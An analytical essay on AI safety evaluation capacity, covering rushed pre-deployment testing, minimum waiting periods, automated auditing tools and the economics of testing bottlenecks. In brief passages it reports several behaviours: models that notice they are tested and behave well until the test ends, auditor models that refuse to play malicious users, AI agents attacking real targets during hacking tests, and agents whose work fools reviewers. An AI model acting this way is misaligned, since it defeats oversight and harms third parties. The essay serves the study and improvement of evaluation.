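Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a longer pilot, in which six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Apollo had warned in September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that such work might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. The limits could leave its team unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards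 would catch them. Apollo already had six people and four months for the work, so more evaluators would not solve that problem.

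## What happens when tests are cut short, and minimum testing periods

Apollo's four months inside OpenAI are unusual. Many outside evaluators get a week or two and hand over whatever they have found by the launch date. An evaluation has no natural end point, so they can shorten it to fit the time available, which prevents a queue from forming.

### Work that ends when the worker decides

*Operations Systems with Discretionary Task Completion* (Hopp, Iravani and Yuen, 2007) studies jobs in which workers must decide how much time to spend on each task. An earlier extended abstract gives engineers, doctors and financial analysts as examples. Bank tellers and checkout clerks, by contrast, do tasks with a clear end.

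Managers can usually absorb irregular demand by keeping spare capacity, holding stock, or making people wait. Hopp and colleagues add a fourth option, which is to let quality vary. They modelled one or two workers facing a queue and worked out how long a worker should spend on each task. They found, surprisingly, that adding capacity can make congestion worse.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A company's only evaluator works 240 days a year, a thorough test takes 20 days, and a new model arrives every 12 days. With thorough tests, the evaluator finishes 12 of the year's 20 models, and the backlog grows by eight. Stopping each test when the next model arrives lets the evaluator finish all 20, with 12 days for each. Thorough tests of all 20 would have taken 400 days, so the company is 160 days short of testing, but its records show no backlog and no late results.

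Now the company hires a second evaluator. Together the two have 480 days, enough to give every model the full 20. Testing each model therefore takes 20 days instead of 12, and by Little's law the average number under test rises from 1 to about 1.7. A manager who made the hire to speed up releases would think it had failed, although every model now gets a thorough test.

Hopp and colleagues also found that pooling workers helps less when tasks are discretionary. In the earlier example, two evaluators who shared a queue cut the average wait from 90 days to 43. Real evaluators would probably have started shortening their tests long before the wait reached 90 days, so sharing a queue would reduce the wait by less, and some of the benefit would be longer tests.

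*Quality–Speed Conundrum* (Anand, Pac and Veeraraghavan, 2011) models the same trade-off in a market. Customers get better service when the provider spends longer with each of them, but they also wait longer, so they weigh quality against price and delay when deciding whether to join the queue. When more providers compete, prices rise and service slows, presumably because each provider has fewer customers and can spend longer with each one and charge more for the better service.

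More competition between evaluation companies might well lead to quicker tests rather than slower and better ones. The customers in that model want quality, but a developer choosing an evaluator may care more about the launch date, since other people bear much of the harm from a missed fault and the public can't easily tell a 10-day test from a 20-day one.

Neither an empty backlog nor an on-time report therefore shows that there are enough evaluators. It would be more useful to know whether tests get shorter when several models arrive together, and which planned tests the evaluators dropped. METR's comment that more effort would probably have raised o3's scores is evidence of this kind.

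### Hospitals and drug reviews

Nobody has published this sort of data for AI evaluators, but researchers have studied hospitals. In *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, Kc and Terwiesch (2009) analysed records from the porters who move patients and from a heart and chest surgery unit. Both sped up when they were busy. A 10% increase in load shortened surgical patients' stays by two days, and a 20% increase cut 30 seconds from a porter's trip.

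Staff slowed down again after long periods of heavy load, and in the surgery unit a 10% increase in overwork was associated with a 2% increase in the likelihood that a patient died. These findings come from operational records rather than an experiment, so other differences between busy and quiet periods could explain part of them. Some of the early speed-up may also have been harmless, for instance if doctors kept patients longer than necessary in quiet weeks. Evaluators under pressure might also save some time without losing any information, but you can't tell from the completion date whether information was lost.

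A later hospital study, *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, found that as a hospital fills, patients' stays first get longer, then shorter as staff hurry, then longer again once staff can't hurry any more. If evaluators behave the same way, a growing queue is a late warning, because it appears after they have shortened tests as much as they can. The study estimated that bringing in flexible staff at busy times could have saved the hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months.

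*Task Selection and Workload* reports that people under pressure also turn to easier tasks, and a laboratory experiment traced this to fatigue and to the sense of progress that comes from finishing something. Workers who did more easy tasks also learned less. A busy evaluation team could similarly complete more tests by running its automated benchmarks and postponing the open-ended investigation that nobody has designed yet.

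The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has target dates for its decisions on new medicines, which are a closer parallel to a launch date. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before the target date with drugs it approved at other times. Safety problems, including withdrawals from the market, were more common among those approved just before the deadline. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers made corrections but stood by the association. Even if the association is real, rushing may not be the whole cause. Reviewers probably take longest over the drugs they have doubts about, and those drugs might have caused more problems regardless of when the FDA approved them.

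### How many trials it takes to see a rare fault

For one simple kind of test, the cost of stopping early is easy to calculate. If a fault appears with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* trials is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a fault that appears once in 1,000 trials, the formula gives these results:

| Trials | Chance of seeing the fault |
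|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 4,600 | 99% |

An evaluator who has time for only 300 of the planned 3,000 trials will miss the fault about three times in four. In the accounting example, release B had a 10% chance of containing a serious fault that would do $1 billion of harm. Testing B with 3,000 such trials would leave an expected harm from a missed fault of 10% × 5% × $1 billion = $5 million. Cutting the tests to 300 trials would raise it to $74 million, more than the $60 million B brings in.

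Small cuts have a much smaller effect. Dropping the last 300 of the 3,000 trials lowers the chance of detection by less than two percentage points. A developer can therefore shorten each evaluation slightly with little loss the first time, but each further trial removed lowers the chance of detection by more than the one before.

By the same formula, an evaluator who finds no fault in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 1%. After 3,000 fault-free trials, the limit is about 0.1%. Customers may use a popular model many millions of times a day. A fault that appears once in a million uses would then occur several times a day, but 3,000 trials would have only a 0.3% chance of finding it beforehand.

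The chance of detecting a fault is lower in practice than the table shows. Evaluators don't recognise a fault every time it occurs, and if they notice it only half the time, 3,000 trials give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%. The trials also aren't independent, because evaluators often run the same scenario many times or write dozens of scenarios from one template. Suppose that the 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and that the fault appears every time in one scenario out of 1,000 and never in the others. The repeats then add nothing, so the evaluator has effectively run 30 trials and has a 3% chance of finding the fault.

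More trials don't help if the test can't trigger the fault. A filter may block every dangerous request in English but let the same request through in another language. In an English-only test *p* is zero, so the chance of detection is zero whether the evaluator runs 300 trials or three million. The same is true if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well until the test ends. Evaluators who suspect this need a different test, which they can rarely design in a short window. Charnock and colleagues add that more time reduces false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a surprising result before they report it. Fewer false alarms could also benefit a developer in a hurry to launch.

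With enough computing power, an evaluator can run thousands of short trials at once and finish in an afternoon, but some faults only show up over time. If a model starts to misbehave after ten days of continuous work, running a hundred copies for one day each won't reveal it. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, expects more problems of this type as models improve, and mentions large groups of cooperating agents, long tasks and models with memory. Extra staff and chips can't fully replace the calendar time needed to find such faults.

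### A floor under testing time

One response to rushed testing is to set a minimum testing period. Without one, if testing is the last step before launch, finishing a day sooner can bring the launch forward by a day. With a 20-day minimum, the company gains nothing if testers finish on day 12, so they may as well use the other eight days to look for more problems.

The best-known minimum testing period is the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluations, uses the same number and says evaluators often need at least that long when a system is substantially new. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes both and gives the dates of METR's work on GPT-5. METR got access on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the launch on 7 August. Its active work took three weeks, and it shared preliminary results on 1 August,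 which left OpenAI six days to react.

The code leaves developers some room. Signing is voluntary, and the 20 days are guidance on how long evaluators should have rather than a ban on launching sooner. Charnock and colleagues point out that signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and time, and that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

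In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could give the government three days and still follow the framework, which sets no minimum testing time.

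Both of those figures apply to public release, but three newer rules cover how a company uses a model internally. Their main purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which in turn help build even better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks Congress to limit the speed of this process by barring companies from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones for an initial 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend that period.

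Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may get longer. He announced it along with a pause on general releases and a delay to the next training run.

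Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The commitment covers only capabilities research, so staff could use the model for safety work or ordinary programming from the first day. It doesn't require anyone to test the model during the 14 days. The period starts "after training", a point that is hard to identify when developers alternate between training and testing and save usable snapshots along the way. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier.

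Wang's proposal, from 11 November, addresses several of these gaps. Lawmakers would set a testing period, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90. Before using a checkpoint (a saved version of a model), a developer would send an auditor its hash, a short code computed from the exact weights. The developer would then have to test that checkpoint and could not use it internally for anything else until the period ended. Submitting the hash would fix when the period starts and prevent the developer from swapping in a different version later. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the period, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, such as a harmful model already doing damage, the auditor could clear one named checkpoint for early use in dealing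 with it.

| Rule | What it blocks | When the clock starts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, at least 20 business days | Nothing directly; it is guidance on evaluators' time | Presumably when evaluators get access | Guidance for companies that sign |
| US framework, up to 30 days | Nothing; the government gets early access | Counted back from release | Voluntary |
| Anthropic, 14 days | Use of the new model for capabilities research | End of training | Voluntary experiment |
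| Amodei, 60 to 90 days | Use of the new model to improve future ones | After training | Proposed law |
| Wang, 10 to 90 days | All internal use except safety testing | When an auditor receives the hash | Proposed law |

Jacob Brinton suggests in *If it's not safe for the public* that companies should use only publicly released models for their internal research. The wait would have no fixed length and would last until the developer released the model. One drawback is that every extra day of testing before launch would also delay the company's research, giving managers a new reason to cut tests short.

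### How much a wait slows things down

A fixed wait before release delays each model, but it need not reduce throughput, the number of models released in a given period. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 40 days and has to hold each one for 20 days. Each model comes out 20 days later than it would have, but the developer still releases one every 40 days because engineers can train the next model while the last one waits.

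Throughput does fall if engineers need the new model to build its successor, which is the situation Amodei's speed limit targets. If they did nothing during the 20-day wait, each cycle would take 60 days instead of 40, and the developer would finish six models in 360 days instead of nine. In practice they would keep working with the previous model. Suppose building the successor takes 40 days with the new model's help and 50 days with the old one's. The engineers do 20 ÷ 50 = 40% of the work during the wait, and the remaining 60% takes 24 days with the new model. The cycle therefore lasts 44 days, four more than it would without the wait.

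Forecasters have tried to estimate this effect for the real proposals, using a computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over research. The model belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's results, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives results from a separate run of the same model. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

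| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
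| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| One six-week delay to pre-training | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The six-week delay has the smallest effect, although it is three times as long as the 14-day wait. It happens only once, and research continues during it, whereas the wait applies to every new AI model. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

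Gould and Bostock explain their title with the reason given above for the 44-day cycle, which is that researchers carry on with the best model already in use, and that model is only slightly behind. Amodei hoped in his first essay that pacing might gain an extra year or two, but they conclude that his proposals would not. Their figures work out to 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting for the short wait and 2.1 for the long one. At 2.1, a full year's delay would need a wait of about 174 days. The ratio seems to fall as waits get longer, so the true figure is probably higher, though this is a rough extrapolation from two points.

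These estimates shouldn't carry much weight individually. Lifland's are medians of wide distributions, and the figures for the longer wait assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from the same model, with the same assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. The general pattern is more believable: waits accumulate over generations, and continuing research offsets part of them. The model also estimates only when new abilities arrive, not how many faults testers would find in the extra time.

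### Objections to fixed waits

A rule that sets only a minimum number of days doesn't guarantee how much testing gets done in that time. Under a 20-day minimum, a company could comply by assigning one junior tester for the full period, while a company that assigned ten experts for ten days would break the rule.

A longer wait doesn't create more testing time either. If a developer files a new checkpoint with Wang's auditor every week, the developer's testers can spend an average of one team-week on each, whether the wait is ten days or 90. By Little's law, the longer wait raises the average number of checkpoints waiting at once from about 1.4 to 13. It would still help testers find slow-developing faults and let them return to a suspicious result. But a developer whose testers are already overloaded would need to hire more of them or file fewer checkpoints.

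Wang worries about the second of those responses. She considered a stricter rule under which developers could not train the next checkpoint until the current one had finished its waiting period. She rejected it for two reasons. Developers would submit fewer versions for testing, because each submission would stop their work. Researchers would also keep inventing better training methods during the halt and could apply them all at once when it ended. Under the rule she prefers, training continues, so submitting a checkpoint disrupts the developer's work much less.

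The effect of a minimum testing period also depends on what it blocks. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 note from the AI Futures Project's circle, argues that delaying a public release can do harm if the company keeps using the model internally, because the gap widens between what the company has and what everyone else can see. Outside researchers and governments have less chance to understand the technology, and the most powerful models stay in few hands. The note recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. It concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and calls its conclusion tentative. The objection applies to long pre-release testing periods like the EU's, and much less to Anthropic's 14 days or Wang's proposal, which don't directly hold back public release.

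Others say Anthropic's wait is far too short. Häggström calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six generations of models would add up to a delay of only 84 days, even if no progress happened during the waits. He thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, whatever its competitors do.

Competition is also the most likely reason Anthropic chose 14 days when its chief executive recommends 60 to 90, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) suggests. Constantin quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and notes that only a day before his essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap. A company with a two-month lead could lose it by waiting 90 days if a rival didn't wait. A federal law would remove this problem between American companies, which is part of the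 case for making the period compulsory, but it would not bind developers in China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably need an international agreement.

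## How fast evaluation capacity can grow, and what that does to the bottleneck argument

A waiting period gives testers more time by slowing everyone else down. Developers could also try to make testing faster. If that were quick and cheap, a shortage of testing would rarely hold back deployment for long, because somebody would fix it within a launch or two. But an evaluation needs several inputs, and some take much longer to increase than others. The times in this table are rough judgements.

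| Input | Time to get more | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Hours to weeks | Price, and usage caps for outsiders |
| Adaptive stopping | Days | Costly tests have few repeats to cut |
| Automated auditing | Days to weeks | People have to check the results |
| Staff from other teams | Weeks | Specialist knowledge |
| Secure test environments | Weeks to months | Engineering work |
| Trials with human subjects | Months | Recruitment and laboratory places |
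| Expert judgement | Months to years | Few qualified people |
| Outside access | Hours, or never | The developer's consent |
| Valid tests of models that notice testing | Unknown | Unsolved research problems |

### Stopping a test when the answer is clear

Evaluators usually fix the number of trials before a test starts. Some of those trials go to questions whose answer is already clear, while other questions are still uncertain at the end. AISI's free tool, optstop, sets the number during the test instead. It plugs into Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations. Inspect lets evaluators skip trials based on earlier results, as AISI's *Early Stopping* explains.

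*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the evaluator plans to ask each one ten times. As the answers come in, optstop updates its estimate of the model's success rate and a credible interval, the range that should contain the true rate with 97% probability. It ends the test once that range is narrower than a set limit (five percentage points in Pilditch's experiments). It makes a similar check on each question, so it can drop the remaining repeats of one question and continue with the others. A second rule ends the test if the interval has practically stopped shrinking, because more data would then add little. If neither condition is met, the test runs to its planned end.

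Pilditch, who works at AISI, tried optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass or fail, a mark from 0 to 10, and a continuous scale) with three levels of performance. Every test ran for its full 2,000 or so trials while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, or 81% on average, and changed the scores by at most 2.2 percentage points. At the average saving, the same computing power would cover about five times as many tests.

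These were favourable conditions. The tests were public benchmarks of maths, science, general knowledge and writing, none of which measured a dangerous ability, and ten repeats of each question left plenty to cut. One of the models was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was very old by 2026. AISI says that leaner tests may save less, though each trial saved is worth more if trials are long and expensive. METR's 170 software tasks are an example. If a model attempted each task once and passed half, the usual formula would give a 97% interval about 17 percentage points wide. This is far above the limit, so optstop would probably let the whole test run.

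Stopping early is riskiest when a model almost never succeeds, since a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so the actual interval has to shrink to one percentage point before testing can stop early. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%.

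Pilditch checked the safeguard separately on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. The test stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7% when the safeguard was off, and after 910 trials with an estimate of 0.8% when it was on. But for this check, Pilditch had set the safeguard to start below 10% instead of the usual 1%. The 2.7% estimate is above 1%, so the test might still have stopped after 120 trials with the default setting.

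Even 910 trials may be too few for safety work. By the formula for rare faults, they give a 60% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 1,000 trials, compared with 86% for the full 2,000. The tool is good for measuring how often a model does something, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can do it at all should usually run more trials.

AISI suggests that cautious evaluators first try optstop on finished tests, then run it in the background without letting it stop anything, and only then turn on stopping. The time saved depends on what else the evaluation involves. If running trials takes two days out of ten, cutting that time by 81% frees 1.6 days. If the evaluator can run all the trials at the same time, optstop may save only money.

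### Automated audits, computing power and borrowed staff

Writing test scenarios by hand is slow, and Anthropic says there are far more possible behaviours than researchers can test manually. It therefore built Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a situation and talks to the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Anthropic announced a second version, with 70 new scenarios, about three months after the first (*Petri 2.0*, 2026).

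Automated red-teaming has helped developers find worrying behaviour before release. However, *ANCHOR* (2026) warns that existing auditor models often refuse or fail when they have to play a malicious user, which makes the model under test look safer than it is.

Someone also has to test the AI auditing agents. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), practitioners who worked with these agents wanted to know whether the attacks were up to date, whether the suggestions were getting repetitive, and how reliably the agents detected failures. The paper recommends evaluating the agents periodically, alongside the model, which uses up some of the time that automation saves.

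Computing power is easier to get. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing contracts in the third quarter of 2026, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company said in its securities filing that this kind of computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. So a large developer can get more computing power at short notice if it is willing to pay extra.

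Testing would need only a tiny share of a developer's computing resources. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was about $9.9 billion for the quarter, or $108 million a day. The $400,000 of computing that Ottenheimer reported for one METR investigation equals about five minutes of that bill. Even if a thorough evaluation needed a hundred times as much, it would cost less than half a day's bill. Usage caps would still be the limit for outside evaluators.

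Developers can also move their own people. In his November essay, Amodei said Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The group of more than 100 is about three times the size of METR's staff, and came from pre-training, reinforcement learning (part of post-training) and inference (running finished models).

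Those employees went to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. None of these is evaluation, though people who build a safeguard will usually test it too. Managers presumably send people where they are most useful, so the choice is weak evidence that Anthropic was shorter of people in those areas than in testing. The company may also have needed more testers, but these engineers lacked the right skills. Someone who makes training runs efficient can probably learn to run a hacking benchmark within weeks, but not to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

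### Inputs that take longer

Some evaluations of a model's dangers require testing people. To find out whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, researchers can give some volunteers the model, give others only the internet, and compare how many in each group finish a harmless version of the task. Suppose 10% succeed without the model and 20% with it. To detect that difference at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, researchers need about 200 people in each group. If the task takes two weeks and the laboratory has room for 20 people, the trial lasts 40 weeks. At one launch every 38 days, the developer would release seven more models in that time.

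With more money, five such laboratories could finish in eight weeks. Large effects are also quicker to find. If the model raised the success rate to 30%, about 60 people in each group would be enough. But money can't shorten the two-week task, and somebody still has to recruit the volunteers and interpret the results.

Expert judgement is hard to expand because the experts are scarce, as METR has found, and hard to automate because nobody can easily check the machine's work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, 2026) discusses "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training pushes AI agents towards work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice. The result could be a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. The paper is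 about alignment research in general, but interpreting a model's strange test results is also a fuzzy task.

The same paper warns that AI systems with shared weights and training may make more correlated mistakes than different people would. If two independent experts each miss a fault 30% of the time, both miss it only 9% of the time. But if copies of one model all have the same blind spots, adding more copies leaves the miss rate at 30%.

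Tests of hacking ability also need a secure place to run. AISI paused its most dangerous tests after AI agents attacked real targets, and was not ready to resume most evaluation until around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Capacity can therefore shrink suddenly as well as grow. Pressure to save time also encourages less secure tests. Axios reports that when Chris Canal of EquiStamp told one AI company that a harder hacking test would require expensive unpublished flaws, the company replied that its model could find new ones on the open internet. That would be faster than buying them, but it seems to mean letting the model search other people's live systems for flaws.

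Access could be the fastest input to expand, since a developer can raise an evaluator's usage cap in an afternoon. It counts as a slow input only because the evaluator can't require the developer to raise the cap.

The hardest input to plan for is a valid test of a model that notices when it is being tested. An add-on to Petri tries to hide the difference between tests and normal use by giving the model the same instructions and surrounding software in both. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts its tests from real, public coding sessions and has an auditor model continue the conversation for several turns, so the auditor doesn't have to invent a believable setting. Both methods should make tests more realistic, but nobody can say how much money or time would make them realistic enough, especially since the next model may be better at spotting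 tests.

### What a day of delay costs

Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. Throughput money (T) is lower because it excludes the cost of serving customers. Subtracting all computing and infrastructure costs, which were 58% of revenue, would leave $77 million a day. But those costs presumably include computing for training and research, which doesn't vary directly with sales, so daily T was probably between $77 million and $185 million.

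A late launch costs the company only what the new model would have added to T, since customers go on paying for the older models. Suppose that is 10% of T, or $7.7 million a day at the lower figure. Suppose also that doubling the test team means hiring 50 people at $1 million each a year, including equipment and overheads. If the larger team brings each of six yearly launches forward by five days, the company gains 30 × $7.7 million = $231 million for spending $50 million. It would break even if each new model added just over 2% to T.

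The 10% is a guess, and new models can also bring in less revenue per use. According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. But revenue still grew by 47% over that period, and a late launch may give customers time to switch permanently to a rival. Amodei, quoted by Lotz, wrote that a six-week delay is "very substantial" in such a close race.

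The exact figures matter less than the gap between what an extra hour of testing is worth and what it costs. If an extra hour brings launches forward and is worth several times its cost, a profit-seeking company will keep buying hours. Each additional hour saves less time than the one before, so the shadow price falls until it is close to what another hour costs. The company may still have a bottleneck at that point, but relieving it would bring in little extra money. Testing can delay launches for years at a profitable developer only if something prevents the developer from buying more of it.

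### Why shortages could last

New testers take time to find and train. Suppose this takes six months and a company hires only for its current workload. If the workload grows 60% a year, roughly the increase in OpenAI launches on Apollo's list, the team will always have about 79% of the capacity it needs, however much the company is willing to pay. But a developer knows its own release plans, so it can hire six months ahead. Hiring lags best explain shortages that follow a surprise, such as a model that is suddenly much better at hacking.

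METR's hiring difficulties fit a second explanation, that money can't quickly buy what is missing. It is less convincing for a developer that can reassign 100 of its own engineers, except where the work needs rare specialists or volunteers. Anthropic's training delay also suggests that some security and alignment work, as opposed to testing, can't be hurried. If a six-week training delay delayed launch equally, it would cost about $320 million at $7.7 million a day. A company that could have bought the same progress in a week would probably have done so.

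People outside the company bear much of the harm from a missed fault, which gives the developer less reason to look for faults. This wouldn't be a serious problem if salaries were the only cost of testing. In the accounting example, spending 100 more hours on release B reduced the expected harm by $25 million. At $1 million per tester per year, those hours cost about $50,000. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm gains $2.5 million from them, so it should still be willing to pay.

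If the extra tests also delay the launch by one day, the developer loses $7.7 million to gain $2.5 million. It therefore skips the tests, even though the harm they would prevent is more than three times the cost of the delay. With enough testers, the developer could fit the 100 hours into the existing schedule and would have no reason to skip the tests. Its incentive to cut is therefore strongest for tests that depend on slow inputs, such as trials with volunteers, because it can't avoid the delay by spending more.

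In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants to keep developers legally liable for harm but disagrees that liability is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees and adds, "The incentives do not line up." Poor incentives explain why a developer might test too little, but not why testing would delay a launch, since a company that cares too little about faults would release the model sooner.

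Another problem with outside testing is that the developer has to supervise the testers and risk its secrets, but gets little of the benefit. AISI says repeated independent tests help governments follow how capabilities and safeguards change, prepare society for new risks and assess threats to national security. Because most of this value goes to others, the developer will probably offer less access than would be best for everyone.

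Amodei says many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he's right, a company with good outside testing gets better staff, and its rivals have a reason to copy it. But this depends on impressing recruits, who can't easily tell a thorough evaluation from a hurried one. Donors and governments can pay the evaluators instead, as they do with METR and AISI, but that doesn't give the evaluators access to developers' models.

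Lags and a shortage of experts could therefore cause testing to delay releases for a while. Under the other two explanations, the main result is that releases go out on time with limited testing.

### When machines replace only part of the work

An economic model can show how far fast inputs make up for slow ones. Let H be the amount of human input, M the amount of machine input and E the resulting evaluation capacity, with all three equal to 1 at the start. One simple assumption is:

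E = 1/(0.5/H + 0.5/M)

A team that evaluates one model at a time might spend 20 days on each evaluation, ten on human work and ten on machine work. If ten times as much machine input makes the machine work ten times as fast, an evaluation takes 11 days, and the team can evaluate 20 ÷ 11 = 1.82 times as many models. Adding still more machine input would always less than double the team's original capacity, because the human work would still take ten days.

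The table keeps H at 1. Its last two columns give the shadow prices of human and machine input, measured in capacity.

| M | Capacity E | Shadow price of H | Shadow price of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 0.0002 |

At first, an extra unit of either input adds the same capacity, so neither is the bottleneck. After a tenfold increase in machines, an extra unit of human input adds 100 times as much capacity as an extra unit of machine input. Doubling the number of people would then raise capacity from 1.82 to 3.33. Cheap automation can therefore create a human bottleneck where there wasn't one, and the bottleneck becomes more pronounced as automation gets cheaper.

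If people can judge one model while machines test the next, the team reaches a capacity of 2 without extra machines. Adding machines would then shorten each evaluation but not increase output.

The results depend heavily on the share of the work that only people can do. If that share were a tenth instead of half, ten times as many machines would raise capacity 5.3-fold, and no number of machines could raise it more than tenfold. That ceiling would keep rising if AI models gradually took over the human share, and AI has improved quickly enough to make this plausible for much of the work. Nobody has measured these shares for safety evaluation, so the formula can illustrate a possibility but can't forecast capacity.

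It also leaves out the time people spend checking automated results. Suppose each unit of M uses up 2% of the human input. Capacity then peaks at about 1.54, when M is a little over 6. It falls to 1.48 at M = 10 and 1.17 at M = 20, because the extra checking leaves people less time for other work. A team in that position would do better to run fewer automated tests, or to make them reliable enough to need less checking.

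### When one bottleneck is the wrong picture

Goldratt's rules assume that people and machines mostly stay at their stations. The four-station line from the queueing example finishes a model every 25 days, the time its slowest team needs for the safeguards. If all four teams could do any of the jobs, they would share the 70 days of work on each model equally and finish one every 17.5 days. Saving a day of work at any station would then help equally, and the constraint would be the total number of people. Anthropic's transfers suggest that a real company is somewhere in between, since engineers can switch to many jobs but not all.

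The single-bottleneck picture is also wrong when several constraints are nearly equal. If internal tests took 24 days instead of 15, halving the 25 days for safeguards would only cut the time between models from 25 days to 24. Managers who expected output to double would see it rise by about 4%. They would do better to plan around both stations than to rank their work by one.

Evaluation quality can also fall if testers shorten their work to meet a launch date. In that case, adding testers improves the evaluations but doesn't make launches earlier. This may be the most common exception to the bottleneck argument in AI.

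Goldratt's theory applies again when evaluation depends on one slow input that nothing can replace. Suppose every release needs a 12-week trial with volunteers, and only one laboratory can run it, one model at a time. The company can then release about 4.3 models a year (52 ÷ 12). Better software, more chips and 100 extra engineers elsewhere would not raise that number, and every week the laboratory sat idle would set the company's whole release schedule back by a week.

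This holds only if the company enforces the trial requirement. If managers can waive the trial, or decide that the new model is close enough to the last one to reuse the old result, the laboratory no longer limits releases. The bottleneck therefore depends on the requirement and how strictly people interpret it when a launch is waiting, as well as on the laboratory's limited capacity.

### Does starting again solve the problem?

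Goldratt's method doesn't require a permanent bottleneck, because its last step is to start again once the constraint has moved. But the steps only help if a constraint stays in place longer than managers take to find and relieve it.

At Anthropic's recent pace, a launch comes every 38 days. Suppose a test team of four can do 20 person-days of testing a week, and the company hires two more people because testing is the bottleneck. The new hires train for eight weeks, and each takes up a day and a half of their colleagues' time every week. Capacity falls to 17 person-days a week during training, then rises to 30. The team doesn't make up the lost work until day 73, just before the second launch on day 76. The first launch gets less testing than if the company had hired nobody, and by the second the bottleneck may have moved to the filters.

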